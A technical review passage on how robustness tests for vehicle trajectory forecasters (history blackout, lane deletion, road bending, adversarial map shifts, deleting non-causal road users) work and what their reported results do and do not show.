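Zeroing the two newest states gives positions of −24, −17.25, −11, 0 and 0 m. Only one position has changed, because the current position was already zero, but the car now appears to cover 11 m in half a second and then stop. If Blackout also zeroes the two newest speeds, the speed column becomes 14, 13, 12, 0 and 0 m/s, which also indicates a standstill. The natural prediction is that the car will stay where it is, but the real car travels 16 m in the next 2 seconds.

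The three remaining states would have been enough to predict this correctly. The steps between them are 6.75 m and 6.25 m. If each further step is half a metre shorter than the last, the car reaches 0 m at the moment of prediction and 16 m two seconds later, as recorded. In this case the whole error comes from the false standstill, not the lost information. The same could be true of much of the error that Distelzweig and colleagues measured, but their description is too short to tell. Stationary cars are also common in training data, which might help explain why their mixed ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose less under Blackout than under the other alterations.

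Blackout distorts the surrounding vehicles' histories more, because zeros place those vehicles at the target's position. Suppose another car is 25 m ahead of the braking car and drives at a steady 8 m/s. In the target's coordinates, its positions are 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25 m. After Blackout of the two newest states, they are 9, 13, 17, 0 and 0 m, so the car appears to jump back onto the target. A parked van and an oncoming bus would move to the same spot, and the road ahead would appear empty. If Blackout comes before LaPred searches for the nearest vehicle ahead in each lane, LaPred may choose the wrong vehicle or find none.

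Zero can mean something different in other forecasters. *Forecast-MAE* (Cheng, Mei and Liu, 2023) describes a vehicle's history by its displacement from one step to the next and supplies its latest position separately. A zero displacement therefore means that the vehicle did not move. If Blackout zeroed only the displacements, every vehicle would appear to stop for a while but would keep its own position.

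### Other ways to remove states

Testers can avoid some of these problems by removing the states differently. The table shows the braking car's positions under five methods, with a question mark for each state flagged as missing.

| Method | Two oldest states missing (m) | Second and third states missing (m) | Two newest states missing (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros without flags | 0, 0, −11, −5.25, 0 | −24, 0, 0, −5.25, 0 | −24, −17.25, −11, 0, 0 |
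| Flagged removal | ?, ?, −11, −5.25, 0 | −24, ?, ?, −5.25, 0 | −24, −17.25, −11, ?, ? |
| Shortened history | −11, −5.25, 0 | Not suitable | −24, −17.25, −11 |
| Repeating the last observed state | No earlier state | −24, −24, −24, −5.25, 0 | −24, −17.25, −11, −11, −11 |
| Linear interpolation | No earlier state | −24, −17.75, −11.5, −5.25, 0 | No later state |

**Flagged removal** works only if the forecaster uses the flags. Some networks leave flagged states out of their calculations. Others receive the flag as an extra input alongside the filler, and must learn during training that the filler is meaningless. Testers can check this by replacing the zeros with another value, such as 50 m. If the prediction changes, the forecaster is still using the filler.

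The position of the gap also matters. Cars that have just come into view have flags of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so this pattern probably appears in a forecaster's training data. The pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 should be much rarer for a target vehicle, because the vehicle's current position defines the coordinate frame.

A shortened history contains no filler. It suits recurrent networks, which read states one at a time and so can accept histories of different lengths. Dropping the two oldest states shows how much the forecaster depends on a long history. Dropping the two newest moves the moment of prediction back by one second. The input is still ordinary driving, but the forecaster has to predict 3 seconds ahead to reach a point that was originally 2 seconds away.

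A forecaster trained on five states but tested on three may fail because the shorter history is unfamiliar. Retraining it on three states removes that problem, so comparing retrained forecasters measures how useful the older states are.

**Repeating the last observed state** also makes the car falsely appear to stop, but at a place where it really was. If the gap is in the middle of the history, the car appears to stand still for one second and then jump 18.75 m in half a second.

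**Linear interpolation** fills the gap with a straight line between the states on either side, so it needs an observation after the gap. In the example, both filled-in positions are within half a metre of the truth, but small position errors can cause much larger errors in a prediction based on acceleration. The first three steps become 6.25 m each and the last remains 5.25 m, so the car seems to drive steadily and then brake hard. A rule that continues the trend of the last two steps would predict 11 m of travel over the next 2 seconds instead of 16 m.

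These methods test different abilities. Removing the oldest part of the history tests how much the forecaster depends on long history, and flagged gaps test how it handles missing data. Unflagged zeros or repeated states at the recent end test how it responds to a false standstill. Comparing zeros with flagged removal on the same slots would separate errors caused by false information from errors caused by lost information, if the forecaster really ignores flagged states. Blackout changes the target and the other vehicles at once, so testers could also change each separately. Removing another vehicle's entire history is closer to deleting that vehicle from the scene.

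### Gaps and errors in real tracking

If Blackout removes the same states from every vehicle's history, it resembles a roughly one-second outage of the whole perception system. The car's software would probably notice such an outage and could flag the missing states.

Ordinary tracking failures are more selective, since a lorry may hide one car but not the next, and a distant vehicle is harder to detect than a close one. Many errors leave no gap. The measured position may jitter around the true one, or the tracker may continue one road user's track with another's positions (an identity switch). If the braking car's track switches to a car in the next lane, the history contains a sudden sideways step, but every flag is still 1.

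In *EgoTraj-Bench*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured errors of this kind for pedestrians. They used recordings in which a mobile robot filmed people from close by while overhead cameras filmed the same scene. They ran a standard detector and tracker on the robot's video, projected the results onto the ground, and matched each noisy history with the clean track from the overhead cameras. The forecaster receives 3.2 seconds of noisy history (eight states) and must predict the clean path over the next 4.8 seconds.

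A state counts as valid if more than 100 pixels of the person are visible and the implied walking speed is below 2 m/s. On average 37% of the states were invalid, and the histories were 0.66 m from the true ones. The 36,947 examples leave out anyone with fewer than three valid states, so the test excludes the longest gaps. Judged by these figures, losing half of the history is not unreasonably high, at least for a small robot among people indoors. A car with lidar and several cameras may lose much less.

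The effect on forecasting accuracy is less certain. The best of the earlier models tested, MoFlow, had a minADE₂₀ of 0.67 m on a simulated set of first-person recordings, compared with about 0.20 m for clean histories. But the simulated histories were much noisier than the real ones, with errors of 1.23 to 5.66 m depending on the location. On the real recordings, MoFlow's error was 0.21 m. BiFlow, a new model that learns to reconstruct the clean history as well as predict the future, had an error of 0.19 m. Liu and colleagues give no clean-history score for these recordings, so it is unclear from their results how much of MoFlow's 0.21 m error is due to noise.

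Liu and colleagues also tested a correction module that fills in only the missing positions. On the real recordings, it helped three of the five earlier models, in one case lowering the error from 0.82 m to 0.63 m. It made the other two worse, and MoFlow's error rose to 0.26 m. They attribute this to errors in the observed positions, from tracking and image distortion, which the module doesn't correct. A corrected position next to an uncorrected one can even create a new jump. Blackout removes states but leaves the remaining ones perfect, so this result counts against using it as a general test of robustness to poor perception. But they did not measure each type of error separately, so the share caused by gaps is unknown.

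### Histories that are complete but wrong

In the opposite case, the history has no gaps but its positions contain errors. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, using surveillance videos of pedestrians and explicitly excluding missing observations and completed identity switches. They trained three forecasters in several ways and tested them all on a real tracker's output. The table gives minADE₂₀ in metres for videos of Oxford's town centre.

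| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Clean tracks, with a filter that smooths the test input | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Clean tracks with artificial noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Artificial noise, guided by a model trained on clean tracks | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Training on artificial noise worked better than training on the tracker's own output. This may be because a forecaster can overfit to patterns in one tracker's output, a possibility the researchers mention. On a second set of videos, VISTA did worse after training on tracker output (0.85 m) than after training on clean tracks (0.76 m). The training and test data come from earlier and later parts of the same videos, so these results are weak evidence of performance at a new location.

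The artificial noise persists over time. If $n_t$ is the error in a position at step *t*, the next error is

$$n_{t+1}=n_t-\theta\,n_t\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t .$$

The term with θ pulls the error back towards zero, and $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise. The scale σ varies by pedestrian and comes from a tracker's measured errors. With the study's θ of 0.15 and a time step of 1, 85% of an error carries over to the next step.

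A position error distorts a car's apparent speed only if it changes from one time step to the next. If every position of the braking car is 1 m too far forward, its speed is still correct, but if one is 1 m too far forward and the next is 1 m too far back, the speed between them is wrong by 4 m/s. In the Oxford videos, training with persistent noise instead of independent noise lowered VISTA's error from 0.92 m to 0.64 m, but MART's only from 0.60 m to 0.58 m.

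Da Silva Martins and colleagues also replace the all-or-nothing validity flag with a measure of how reliable each position is. They represent each state as a probability distribution over positions, which is wider if the detector was unsure or if several detections could belong to the same person. For example, two equally likely detections 2 m apart add a standard deviation of 1 m along the line between them.

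The forecaster's output is also a distribution, so it can be checked for overconfidence. When VISTA was trained only on clean tracks, the regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time contained it 25.6% of the time. Training with noise and guidance raised this to 86.2%, but it also increased the average region from 0.84 to 8.03 m². The larger regions would leave planners less free space.

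### Real tracking errors for vehicles

Both studies concern pedestrians. An older paper, *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021), covers vehicles. It tested the forecaster Trajectron++ on nuScenes, using human-annotated tracks and the output of a lidar-based detector and tracker. The table gives the distance between the average predicted position and the recorded one.

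| Source of the history | After 1 s (m) | After 2 s (m) | After 3 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated tracks | 0.46 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Detector and tracker | 1.02 | 2.15 | 3.66 |

The researchers trained the forecaster on tracker output before testing it on tracker output, so its training data already included these kinds of errors. The increase therefore mostly reflects poorer information, though the two tests may not cover exactly the same vehicles.

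In relative terms, the error grew most at the shortest horizon, where it more than doubled. A slightly wrong starting position would produce this pattern. A false standstill produces a different one. If a forecaster predicts that the braking car will stay where it is, its error is 9 m after one second and 16 m after two. Plotting the error at each time step would help testers see whether Blackout acts as missing information or as a false stop.

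Ivanovic and colleagues also found that giving a forecaster the tracker's uncertainty as an input was not enough to make its predictions less overconfident. The usual training objective still rewarded narrow predictions, so they added a penalty for predicted distributions that did not match the tracker's uncertainty. Adding validity flags to the input may likewise do little unless training teaches the forecaster to respond to them.

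### Forecasters trained on incomplete histories

Some forecasters are trained on scenes with parts missing, so scenes with missing history may resemble their training data. In the first training stage of *Forecast-MAE*, an early example, Cheng and colleagues hide the entire history of some road users, the entire future of the others, and about half of the lane segments, and the model has to reconstruct them. Hiding the history of 40% to 50% of road users worked best.

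The purpose was to improve ordinary forecasts, and the gain was small. On one set of validation scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset, minADE₆ fell from 0.811 m to 0.801 m. For tests like Blackout, it matters more that the model was trained on many scenes in which about half of the road users have no history, because removing history may then be much less out-of-distribution.

That does not make Blackout in-distribution for *Forecast-MAE*. In pretraining, each hidden history is left out of the encoder entirely, rather than partly replaced with zeros, and the model receives that road user's future instead. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tune the model on complete histories, which may weaken what it learnt about missing ones.

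Training matches the test more closely when developers hide random states within each training history, using the same filler and flags as the test. A low error then shows that the forecaster can handle the kind of gaps it was trained on. It is weak evidence about real occlusions because, as Liu and colleagues object, random masking does not reproduce the structured gaps that occur in real perception.

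A ranking of forecasters under Blackout may therefore reflect their training data more than their design. To interpret the ranking, readers need to know how many states were missing in training, where in the history they were missing and what values replaced them. For a forecaster trained on flagged gaps of up to one second, an OOD test would need longer gaps, gaps in unfamiliar positions or zeros that the flags wrongly mark as valid.

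## Deleting and changing lanes

LaneDeletion removes three quarters of the lanes from the map and leaves every history unchanged. The deleted lanes still exist on the real road, so the target may drive along one in the recorded future. The test therefore measures how well a forecaster performs when its map lacks lanes the car can use. The difficulty depends on which lanes are removed and on each forecaster's definition of a lane.

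### How a map stores lanes

Maps for self-driving cars divide each lane into segments. Each segment has a centreline, which is a row of points along the middle of the lane, and links to other segments. In the version Deo and colleagues use for PGP, each point has a position, a heading, and two markers that show whether it lies on a stop line or a pedestrian crossing.

A segment links to several next segments where its lane forks, and several segments can link to the same next segment where lanes merge. PGP adds a lane-change link only between segments that are close together and point in similar directions. This prevents false lane changes inside junctions, where lanes cross.

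Suppose a car drives at a steady 8 m/s on segment A, which is 20 m long. Segment B follows A, and after B the lane forks into C, which goes straight, and E, which turns right. The car is 5 m into segment A at the moment of prediction and travels 48 m in the next 6 seconds, so it ends 53 m from the start of A, on segment C. Its route is A–B–C.

### The LaneDeletion procedure

In pseudocode, the procedure could look like this:

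```
LANE_DELETION(lanes, links, seed)
    start the random number generator from seed
    keep = a random quarter of lanes
    remove every lane that is not in keep
    remove every link that starts or ends at a removed lane
    return lanes, links
```

Distelzweig and colleagues specify only the random choice of three quarters of the lanes. They don't say how to repair links or what to do when a target has no lanes left nearby. The fourth step of the pseudocode is therefore an assumption, but some such step is necessary because a link can't lead to a deleted segment.

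Repairing the links between lane segments after a deletion would make the test milder. If the software deletes segment B, it could then link A directly to C, so that a forecaster could still find the route despite the 20 m gap in its centreline. Without the repair, A becomes a dead end. A forecaster that searches for routes could behave very differently on the two maps, even though they contain the same segments.

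### A route through 40 segments

If the map around the car has 40 segments, LaneDeletion leaves 10. Any given segment survives with a probability of 10/40, or 25%. The probability that all of A, B and C survive is much lower:

$$\frac{10}{40}\times\frac{9}{39}\times\frac{8}{38}\approx 0.012$$

That is 1.2%, or about one scene in 82. The other outcomes for the three-segment route are:

| Segments of the route that survive | Probability |
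|---|---|
| None | 41.1% |
| One | 44.0% |
| Two | 13.7% |
| All three | 1.2% |

A link survives only if the segments at both ends do. If 10 of 40 segments remain, the probability of this is (10/40)(9/39), or 5.8%, so deleting 75% of the segments removes about 94% of the links. This usually leaves a few scattered segments, most of which don't lead to another segment.

The target car can also lose all the lanes around it. If four of the 40 segments are near the car, the probability that none survives is (30/40)(29/39)(28/38)(27/37), or 30%. In those scenes the car appears to drive across an area without roads, and the nearest surviving lane may belong to another street. An average over all altered scenes mixes these scenes with the few where the whole route is intact. Testers could instead report the error separately for each number of surviving route segments.

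### Choosing which lanes to delete

Random deletion does not show why a forecaster fails. It may have lost the lane it needed, or the map as a whole may look strange to it. More selective deletions can help separate the two:

| Deletion | Segments removed in the example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 of 40 | Response to a mostly missing, broken-up map |
| Only the route taken | A, B and C | Prediction when the right lane is missing and others are present |
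| Only segments off the route | 30 of the other 37 | Response to a sparse map that still contains the right lane |
| One connected area | For example, everything more than 30 m ahead | Response to a gap such as a blocked view might cause |

The first and third deletions remove the same number of segments, so comparing them would show how much of the error comes from losing the route. The comparison is imperfect, because deleting the other lanes also gives the forecaster information about the route. If E is deleted and C remains, the forecaster no longer has to consider a right turn, and its error could even fall below its error on the original scene.

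Deleting only the route taken has the opposite effect. The remaining lanes all lead to places where the car did not go, so the map is misleading as well as incomplete. Both tests use the recorded future to decide which lanes count as the route. This is acceptable in an experiment, but a random fault in a map would not depend on which lane a particular car is about to take.

Removing a connected area of the map is closer to a plausible fault, because the segments near the car keep their links and the map ends too soon. If it ends 30 m ahead, the forecaster has map data for only the first 30 m of the 48 m that the car will drive.

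### What LaPred loses

LaPred, PGP and LAformer each prepare the map in their own way, so the same rule removes different things from each of them.

LaPred builds its candidate lanes from segments within a search radius of the target, for example 10 m, and keeps the nearest ones. Kim and colleagues assume that the lane the target will follow is always among them. The network then averages the information from all candidates, using weights that add up to 1.

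LaneDeletion can break the assumption. LaPred's weights still add up to 1, so it cannot represent the case where no candidate fits and has to distribute the weight among the remaining lanes. But the network also passes the target's past motion directly to the part that produces the paths, so it can still predict from that motion when the lanes don't help.

The effect also depends on whether the deletion happens before or after LaPred builds its candidates. Distelzweig and colleagues probably delete complete candidates afterwards. Candidates can overlap: in the example, one runs along A, B and C, and another along A, B and E. If the first is deleted and the second is kept, LaPred still has the first 35 of the 48 metres that the car will drive. Deleting segments before LaPred builds its candidates would do more damage, because a missing B would cut off both candidates after A.

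If testers replace deleted lane candidates with vectors of zeros, LaPred receives a kind of input it has already learnt to handle from training scenes with few lanes.

### What PGP loses

PGP needs routes instead of complete lanes, and it samples them one piece of centreline at a time. At each piece *u*, it gives every possible next piece *v* a score, based on the target's motion and on both pieces. One of the options is always to end the route there. The probability of moving to *v* is

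$$\pi(v\mid u)=\frac{e^{\,\text{score}(u,v)}}{\sum_{w} e^{\,\text{score}(u,w)}}\,,$$

where the sum covers all options at *u*. If a piece disappears, its term drops out of the sum and the probabilities of the other options rise. Suppose that PGP gives the car on segment B a 70% probability of continuing to C, 20% of turning right onto E and 10% of ending its route on B. Without C, and if the other scores stay the same, the right turn rises to 67% and the early end to 33%. The car's history has not changed, but PGP now expects a turn.

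If E is also missing, every route that reaches B ends there. In training, PGP learns routes from the pieces that real cars passed in the next 6 seconds, so a short route normally belongs to a slow or stopping car. Scattered dead ends could therefore make PGP predict that a moving car will stop, much as unflagged zeros in a history can.

The rest of the network has little information with which to correct a wrong route. PGP predicts a path from the target's motion, a random vector that varies the speed profile, and a summary of the map along the sampled route only. Deo and colleagues consider this selectivity an advantage because each prediction uses only the relevant part of the map. They also note that when only one route is plausible, the model can use all of its *k* paths for different speeds along it. On an altered map, this selectivity is a weakness because all *k* paths may follow the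 one wrong route that remains. Taking the minimum error over the *k* paths, as minADE does, then does little to reduce the measured error.

LaneDeletion changes the map, but it can also hide other road users from PGP and LaPred. PGP attaches road users' histories to nearby pieces of lane, and these histories reach the final prediction only through the pieces on the sampled route. When a piece is deleted, PGP loses the information attached to it about a car waiting there. LaPred selects one vehicle for each candidate lane, so deleting a lane can also remove information about its selected vehicle.

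### What LAformer loses, and why the test is unequal

LAformer focuses on the lane segments that it scores as most probable for the target. The nuPlan version in *Driving is a Game* uses the two highest-scoring segments. When segments are deleted, it uses the two highest-scoring segments that remain.

If LAformer would have chosen two particular segments out of 40, both survive LaneDeletion with a probability of 5.8%, and at least one does with a probability of 44%. LAformer does not need an unbroken chain of links to use a segment, so a surviving piece of the right lane can still indicate the direction of the road, even if everything between it and the car is missing.

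| Forecaster | What counts as a lane | What deletion removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred | A long candidate lane near the target | A candidate and possibly the vehicle ahead on it | The target's motion and overlapping candidates |
| PGP | A piece of centreline up to 20 m long | Routes through the piece and information about traffic near it | The target's motion, shorter routes and wrong routes |
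| LAformer | A segment of centreline | The features of that segment | The target's motion, other road users and isolated segments |

A deletion rate of three quarters therefore doesn't test the two models equally. For LaPred, one of eight overlapping candidates may contain most of the correct lane, whereas PGP needs several consecutive short pieces. This would fit the results of Distelzweig and colleagues, in which LaneDeletion raised minADE₅ by 1.41 m for PGP but only by 0.17 m for LaPred and 0.13 m for LAformer. PGP also had the lowest error on the original scenes, so the larger increase doesn't show that its design is worse in general, since a forecaster that makes good use of the map can lose more accuracy when the map is wrong.

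A fairer comparison would delete segments from the city map once, before each forecaster prepares its own input. All three would then receive versions of the same incomplete map, so differences in their errors would come from the forecasters and not from three separate definitions of a lane. Using the same random draws and varying the deletion rate from, say, 10% to 75% would also show whether PGP fails suddenly once its routes break.

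### Bending the road

Other tests keep all the lanes and change their shape. An early example is *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2022), in which Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues bent recorded roads and checked whether forecasters still predicted paths on the road. Each bend was a single smooth turn, a double turn, or a side-to-side ripple.

A bend moves each point of the map sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead it is. A point *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the side moves to (*x*, *y* + *f*(*x*)). For example, let *f*(*x*) be zero for the first 10 m and (*x* − 10)²/40 after that. The road then shifts sideways by 2.5 m at 20 m ahead and by 10 m at 30 m ahead. The links between segments don't change, so the map remains complete and connected.

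A car can be moving too fast to follow a bend. Following a curve of radius *R* at speed *v* requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*. The bend in the example starts with a radius of 20 m. At 10 m/s, the car needs 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. At 20 m/s, it would need 20 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide, so a forecaster would be right to predict a path off the road.

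For this reason, Bahari and colleagues scale the observed history to make the scene physically feasible. Multiplying the braking car's positions by 0.7 gives −16.8, −12.1, −7.7, −3.7 and 0 m. The current speed falls to 7 m/s and the sideways acceleration in the bend to 2.45 m/s². The new scene then differs from the original in both history and road shape, so a careful test would also run the slower history on the original road.

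The recorded future no longer fits the bent road either, so a prediction's distance from it would be a poor measure. Bahari and colleagues instead report the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point is off the road. The table gives these percentages, which exclude trivial scenes such as those with a stationary car.

| Method | Original roads | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all bends |
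|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 92% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| WIMP | 1% | 80% | 71% | 77% | 82% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 65% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| MPC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three methods are neural forecasters. MPC (model predictive control) comes from vehicle planning and calculates a drivable path along a given road. Its perfect score suggests that the bends were drivable and that the map contained the information needed to follow them. The score is not evidence that MPC predicts drivers better, since a path can stay on the road and still be far from where the car goes.

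These percentages describe worst cases, because a search tries many bends for each scene and keeps the most harmful one. They therefore depend on how good the search is. In a comparison of search methods on LaneGCN, the forecaster's predictions left the road in 66% of scenes when the search tried a fixed set of bends one by one. Bayesian optimisation, a more sophisticated method, reached only 40% and took four times as long. A random bend would presumably do less harm than one found by either method.

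To check that such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues searched real maps for places with similar shapes. They show nine, labelled Paris, New York, Hong Kong and New Mexico (although the coordinates for the last are in Mexico City). The forecaster's predictions left the road at four and stayed on it at five. This counts against the objection that the failures occur only on impossible roads. But nine chosen examples can't show how common the failures are. Testing on road layouts kept out of training is a different method.

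### Reusing the bent roads

*Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of bends to Argoverse 2. Its model generates traffic for simulations by placing road users on a map and producing 6 seconds of movement for each without any history, so its results are only indirectly relevant to forecasters.

The main version builds candidate paths by following the lane's centreline at various speeds and sideways offsets, so the candidates bend with the road. During generation on bent maps, the software also pulls each path towards its nearest candidate. The table compares this version with one without candidates and with a simpler baseline.

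| Model | Final distance from centreline, original (m) | Final distance from centreline, bent (m) | Average error, original (m) | Average error, bent (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.63 | 2.48 | 7.84 | 8.32 |
| Without candidates | 1.25 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 2.60 |
| With candidates | 1.37 | 1.52 | 2.57 | 3.07 |

The candidates kept the paths closer to the bent lanes, but not to the recorded drives. The version without candidates had the lower average error on both sets of maps. Part of the gain on bent roads follows from the method, because the software steers the paths towards the same lanes used to measure them.

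The baseline had the lowest off-road rate of the three on the bent roads, at 4.98%. Lee and colleagues explain that most of its road users hardly moved from their starting positions. A model can therefore get a low off-road rate by predicting that cars will stand still, so a bent-road test should also report the distance travelled.

### Shifting lanes to cause the largest error

*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) looks for small map changes that do as much harm as possible. In its scenario, an attacker gains access to the server from which a car downloads its maps and makes changes too small to notice. The car's forecaster then predicts wrong paths for the traffic around it.

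The tests covered four forecasters on nuScenes, including PGP and LaPred. For these two, the attack moves the points of the centrelines but deletes nothing. Each coordinate can change by at most 1.0, presumably metres. A white-box attack has full access to the network and calculates, in 100 small steps, how each point should move to increase the error. A black-box attack can only submit altered maps and observe the predictions. It searches with a swarm of 100 trial solutions that gradually move towards the best ones found.

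| Forecaster and measure | Original (m) | Black-box attack (m) | White-box attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, minADE₁₀ | 0.94 | 1.26 | 1.61 |
| PGP, minFDE₁₀ | 1.55 | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| LaPred, minADE₁₀ | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| LaPred, minFDE₁₀ | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.91 |

The study's headline figure, a 29% to 110% rise in error, combines two different measures. The 29% is the rise in LaPred's average error and the 110% is the rise in PGP's final error, each averaged over the two kinds of attack. The white-box attack alone raised PGP's final error by 131%.

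A change of 1 m can matter even in a lane that may be 3.5 m wide, because the attack can move neighbouring points in opposite directions. If two points are 2 m apart and one moves 1 m to the left and the other 1 m to the right, the line between them turns by 45 degrees. PGP also receives a heading for each point. The attack doesn't change these headings, so they then contradict the positions, as they can in a reversed history.

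Some of LaPred's resistance seems to come from its first layer, which combines neighbouring points and so smooths out jagged changes. On a subset of only ten scenarios, the white-box attack raised the network's average error by 55% with this layer, and by 108% after Zheng and colleagues removed it and retrained the network. Smoothing the lanes before they reach the forecaster also reduced the effect of the attacks on PGP and LaPred, but only by about a quarter.

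The attacks probably overstate the danger from ordinary map errors, and perhaps from real attackers too. The method calculates a separate map for each target and each moment, using the recorded future to find the change that most harms the forecast. An attacker who alters a map on a server has to choose one version for everyone and does not know where each car will go. LaneDeletion is much cruder, but it chooses at random, regardless of the forecaster's weaknesses, so its average result is closer to an expected error than to a worst case.

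### Errors in real maps

Even stored maps made for research contain mistakes. Bahari and colleagues found that few predictions left the road in their original, unbent scenes, and they attribute most of those to errors in the map's drivable area rather than to the forecasters. Lee and colleagues count a path as off-road if it is more than 4 m from a lane's centreline, and 5.49% of the recorded drives in their test are off-road by this definition. Some of those road users may have left the lanes, for instance to park, so the figure is not a measure of map error, but it does show that an off-road rate of zero would be the wrong target for that test.

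The errors are likely to be larger when a car builds its map from camera and lidar data while it drives. This avoids the cost of surveying a city in advance, but the car can map only what its sensors detect. A lorry may hide the entrance to a side street, a distant lane may end too early on the map, and worn markings may lead the software to merge two lanes into one. A centreline can also be slightly misplaced along its whole length.

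These errors would have a pattern that random deletion lacks. If a lorry hides eight neighbouring segments to the right of the car in the example, the turn onto E may disappear while A, B and C all remain, with their links. The forecaster would lose one option but keep a usable route. LaneDeletion leaves that route whole in only 1.2% of scenes. Gradual shifts of a centreline also differ from the jagged shifts in the map attacks, and smoothing would not correct the gradual ones.

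Deleting connected areas, shortening distant lanes and shifting whole centrelines would imitate these faults better. Testers could set the size of each change by comparing maps built from sensor data with surveyed maps of the same streets. They could also run a forecaster twice on each recording, once with each map, instead of imitating the faults, much as Ivanovic and colleagues compared annotated tracks with a tracker's output. The difference in error would reflect missing, shifted and wrongly linked lanes in the proportions that mapping system produces.

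## Removing other road users

If a van parked on a side street did not affect the target driver's path, deleting it from the recorded scene should not change the correct prediction. Testers can therefore treat any change in a forecaster's prediction as an error, provided they know which road users are irrelevant. They cannot do this when they reverse histories or remove lanes, because nobody knows how much a good forecaster's prediction should change in those cases.

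In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo asked people to judge which road users influenced the target vehicle's driving. They released the test in 2022 and published it at a robotics conference in 2024. The target vehicle is the recording car, because its cameras and lidar show the traffic from the driver's position.

### Labelling and deleting road users

The labellers watched 20-second recordings from the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, and were instructed to include doubtful cases. Five people labelled each scene. A road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it, and as non-causal otherwise.

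This rule is cautious because deleting a relevant car can change the correct answer, while keeping an irrelevant one does little harm. The labels also apply to the full 20-second recording, although a test example lasts only 9.1 seconds, so a cyclist who matters only near the end of a recording stays in every example cut from it.

On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Their mean distance from the recording car was 28.4 m, compared with 49.4 m for all road users. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal road users, but 24% were marked by only one, so a sixth labeller would probably have added more. The non-causal group may therefore still contain a few road users who influenced the driver.

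Roelofs and colleagues then made four altered versions of the data:

| Version | Who disappears | Should the prediction change? |
|---|---|---|
| RemoveNoncausal | All non-causal road users | No |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | As many randomly chosen non-causal road users as the scene has causal ones | No |
| RemoveStatic | Everyone who moves by no more than 0.1 m | Sometimes, because some stationary road users matter |
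| RemoveCausal | All causal road users | Often |

To delete a road user, the software sets its validity flags to 0 at every time step. The researchers checked that each forecaster ignores states marked invalid, so deleted vehicles don't turn into false stationary cars the way they can under Blackout.

The test covered three forecasters: the recurrent network MultiPath++ and the Transformers Wayformer and SceneTransformer. Each received a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights, and returned six paths. Some versions were trained to predict only the recording car, and others to predict all road users.

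### Two ways to measure the change

Errors fell in many of the altered scenes. For MultiPath++, 43% of scenes had a lower minADE after the deletion of all non-causal road users. Rises and falls partly cancel in an average, so Roelofs and colleagues measured the size of the change in each scene, regardless of its direction. If $e_i$ is the minADE in scene *i* before the deletion and $e'_i$ the minADE after it, their measure for *n* scenes is

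$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert e'_i-e_i\rvert .$$

For example, suppose the errors in two scenes are 0.2 m and 0.6 m, and both become 0.4 m. The mean error stays at 0.4 m, but the mean absolute change is 0.2 m, or 50% of the original mean error.

This measure still depends on the recorded future, so the second measure compares the predictions directly. It marks every cell of a 0.5 m grid that the six original paths touch, and does the same for the six new paths. It then divides the number of cells in both sets by the number in at least one set. The result, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no overlap.

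If a forecaster predicts 16 m of straight travel before the deletion and 32 m after it, the paths touch about 32 and 64 cells, so the IoU is 0.5. The IoU does not depend on speed or probability. A prediction that the car will brake and then catch up can touch the same cells as a prediction that it will drive steadily. The IoU is then 1, even though a planner would need to treat the two predictions differently.

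### What the 25 to 38% means

The table shows the results of deleting all non-causal road users. The "joint" version of SceneTransformer predicts combined futures for several road users, while the "marginal" version predicts each road user's future separately.

| Forecaster | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Rise in the mean | Abs(Δ) (m) | Abs(Δ) relative to minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
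| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 5.1% | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 6.0% | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 3.3% | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, all road users | 0.900 | 0.945 | 5.0% | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer, all road users, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 2.2% | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| SceneTransformer, all road users, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 7.5% | 0.081 | 26.6% |

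The study's headline figure, a 25 to 38% relative change in minADE, comes from the last column. It measures how unstable the errors are from scene to scene, not the loss in mean accuracy, which was only 2 to 8%.

In most scenes the change was 0.1 m or less, but in some it exceeded 1 m, and the largest was about 8 m. In one scene, SceneTransformer's error rose from 0.28 m to 4.17 m because its predicted paths no longer included the right turn the car made. A 5% rise in the mean can hide a few failures of this size, which are the ones that matter for safety.

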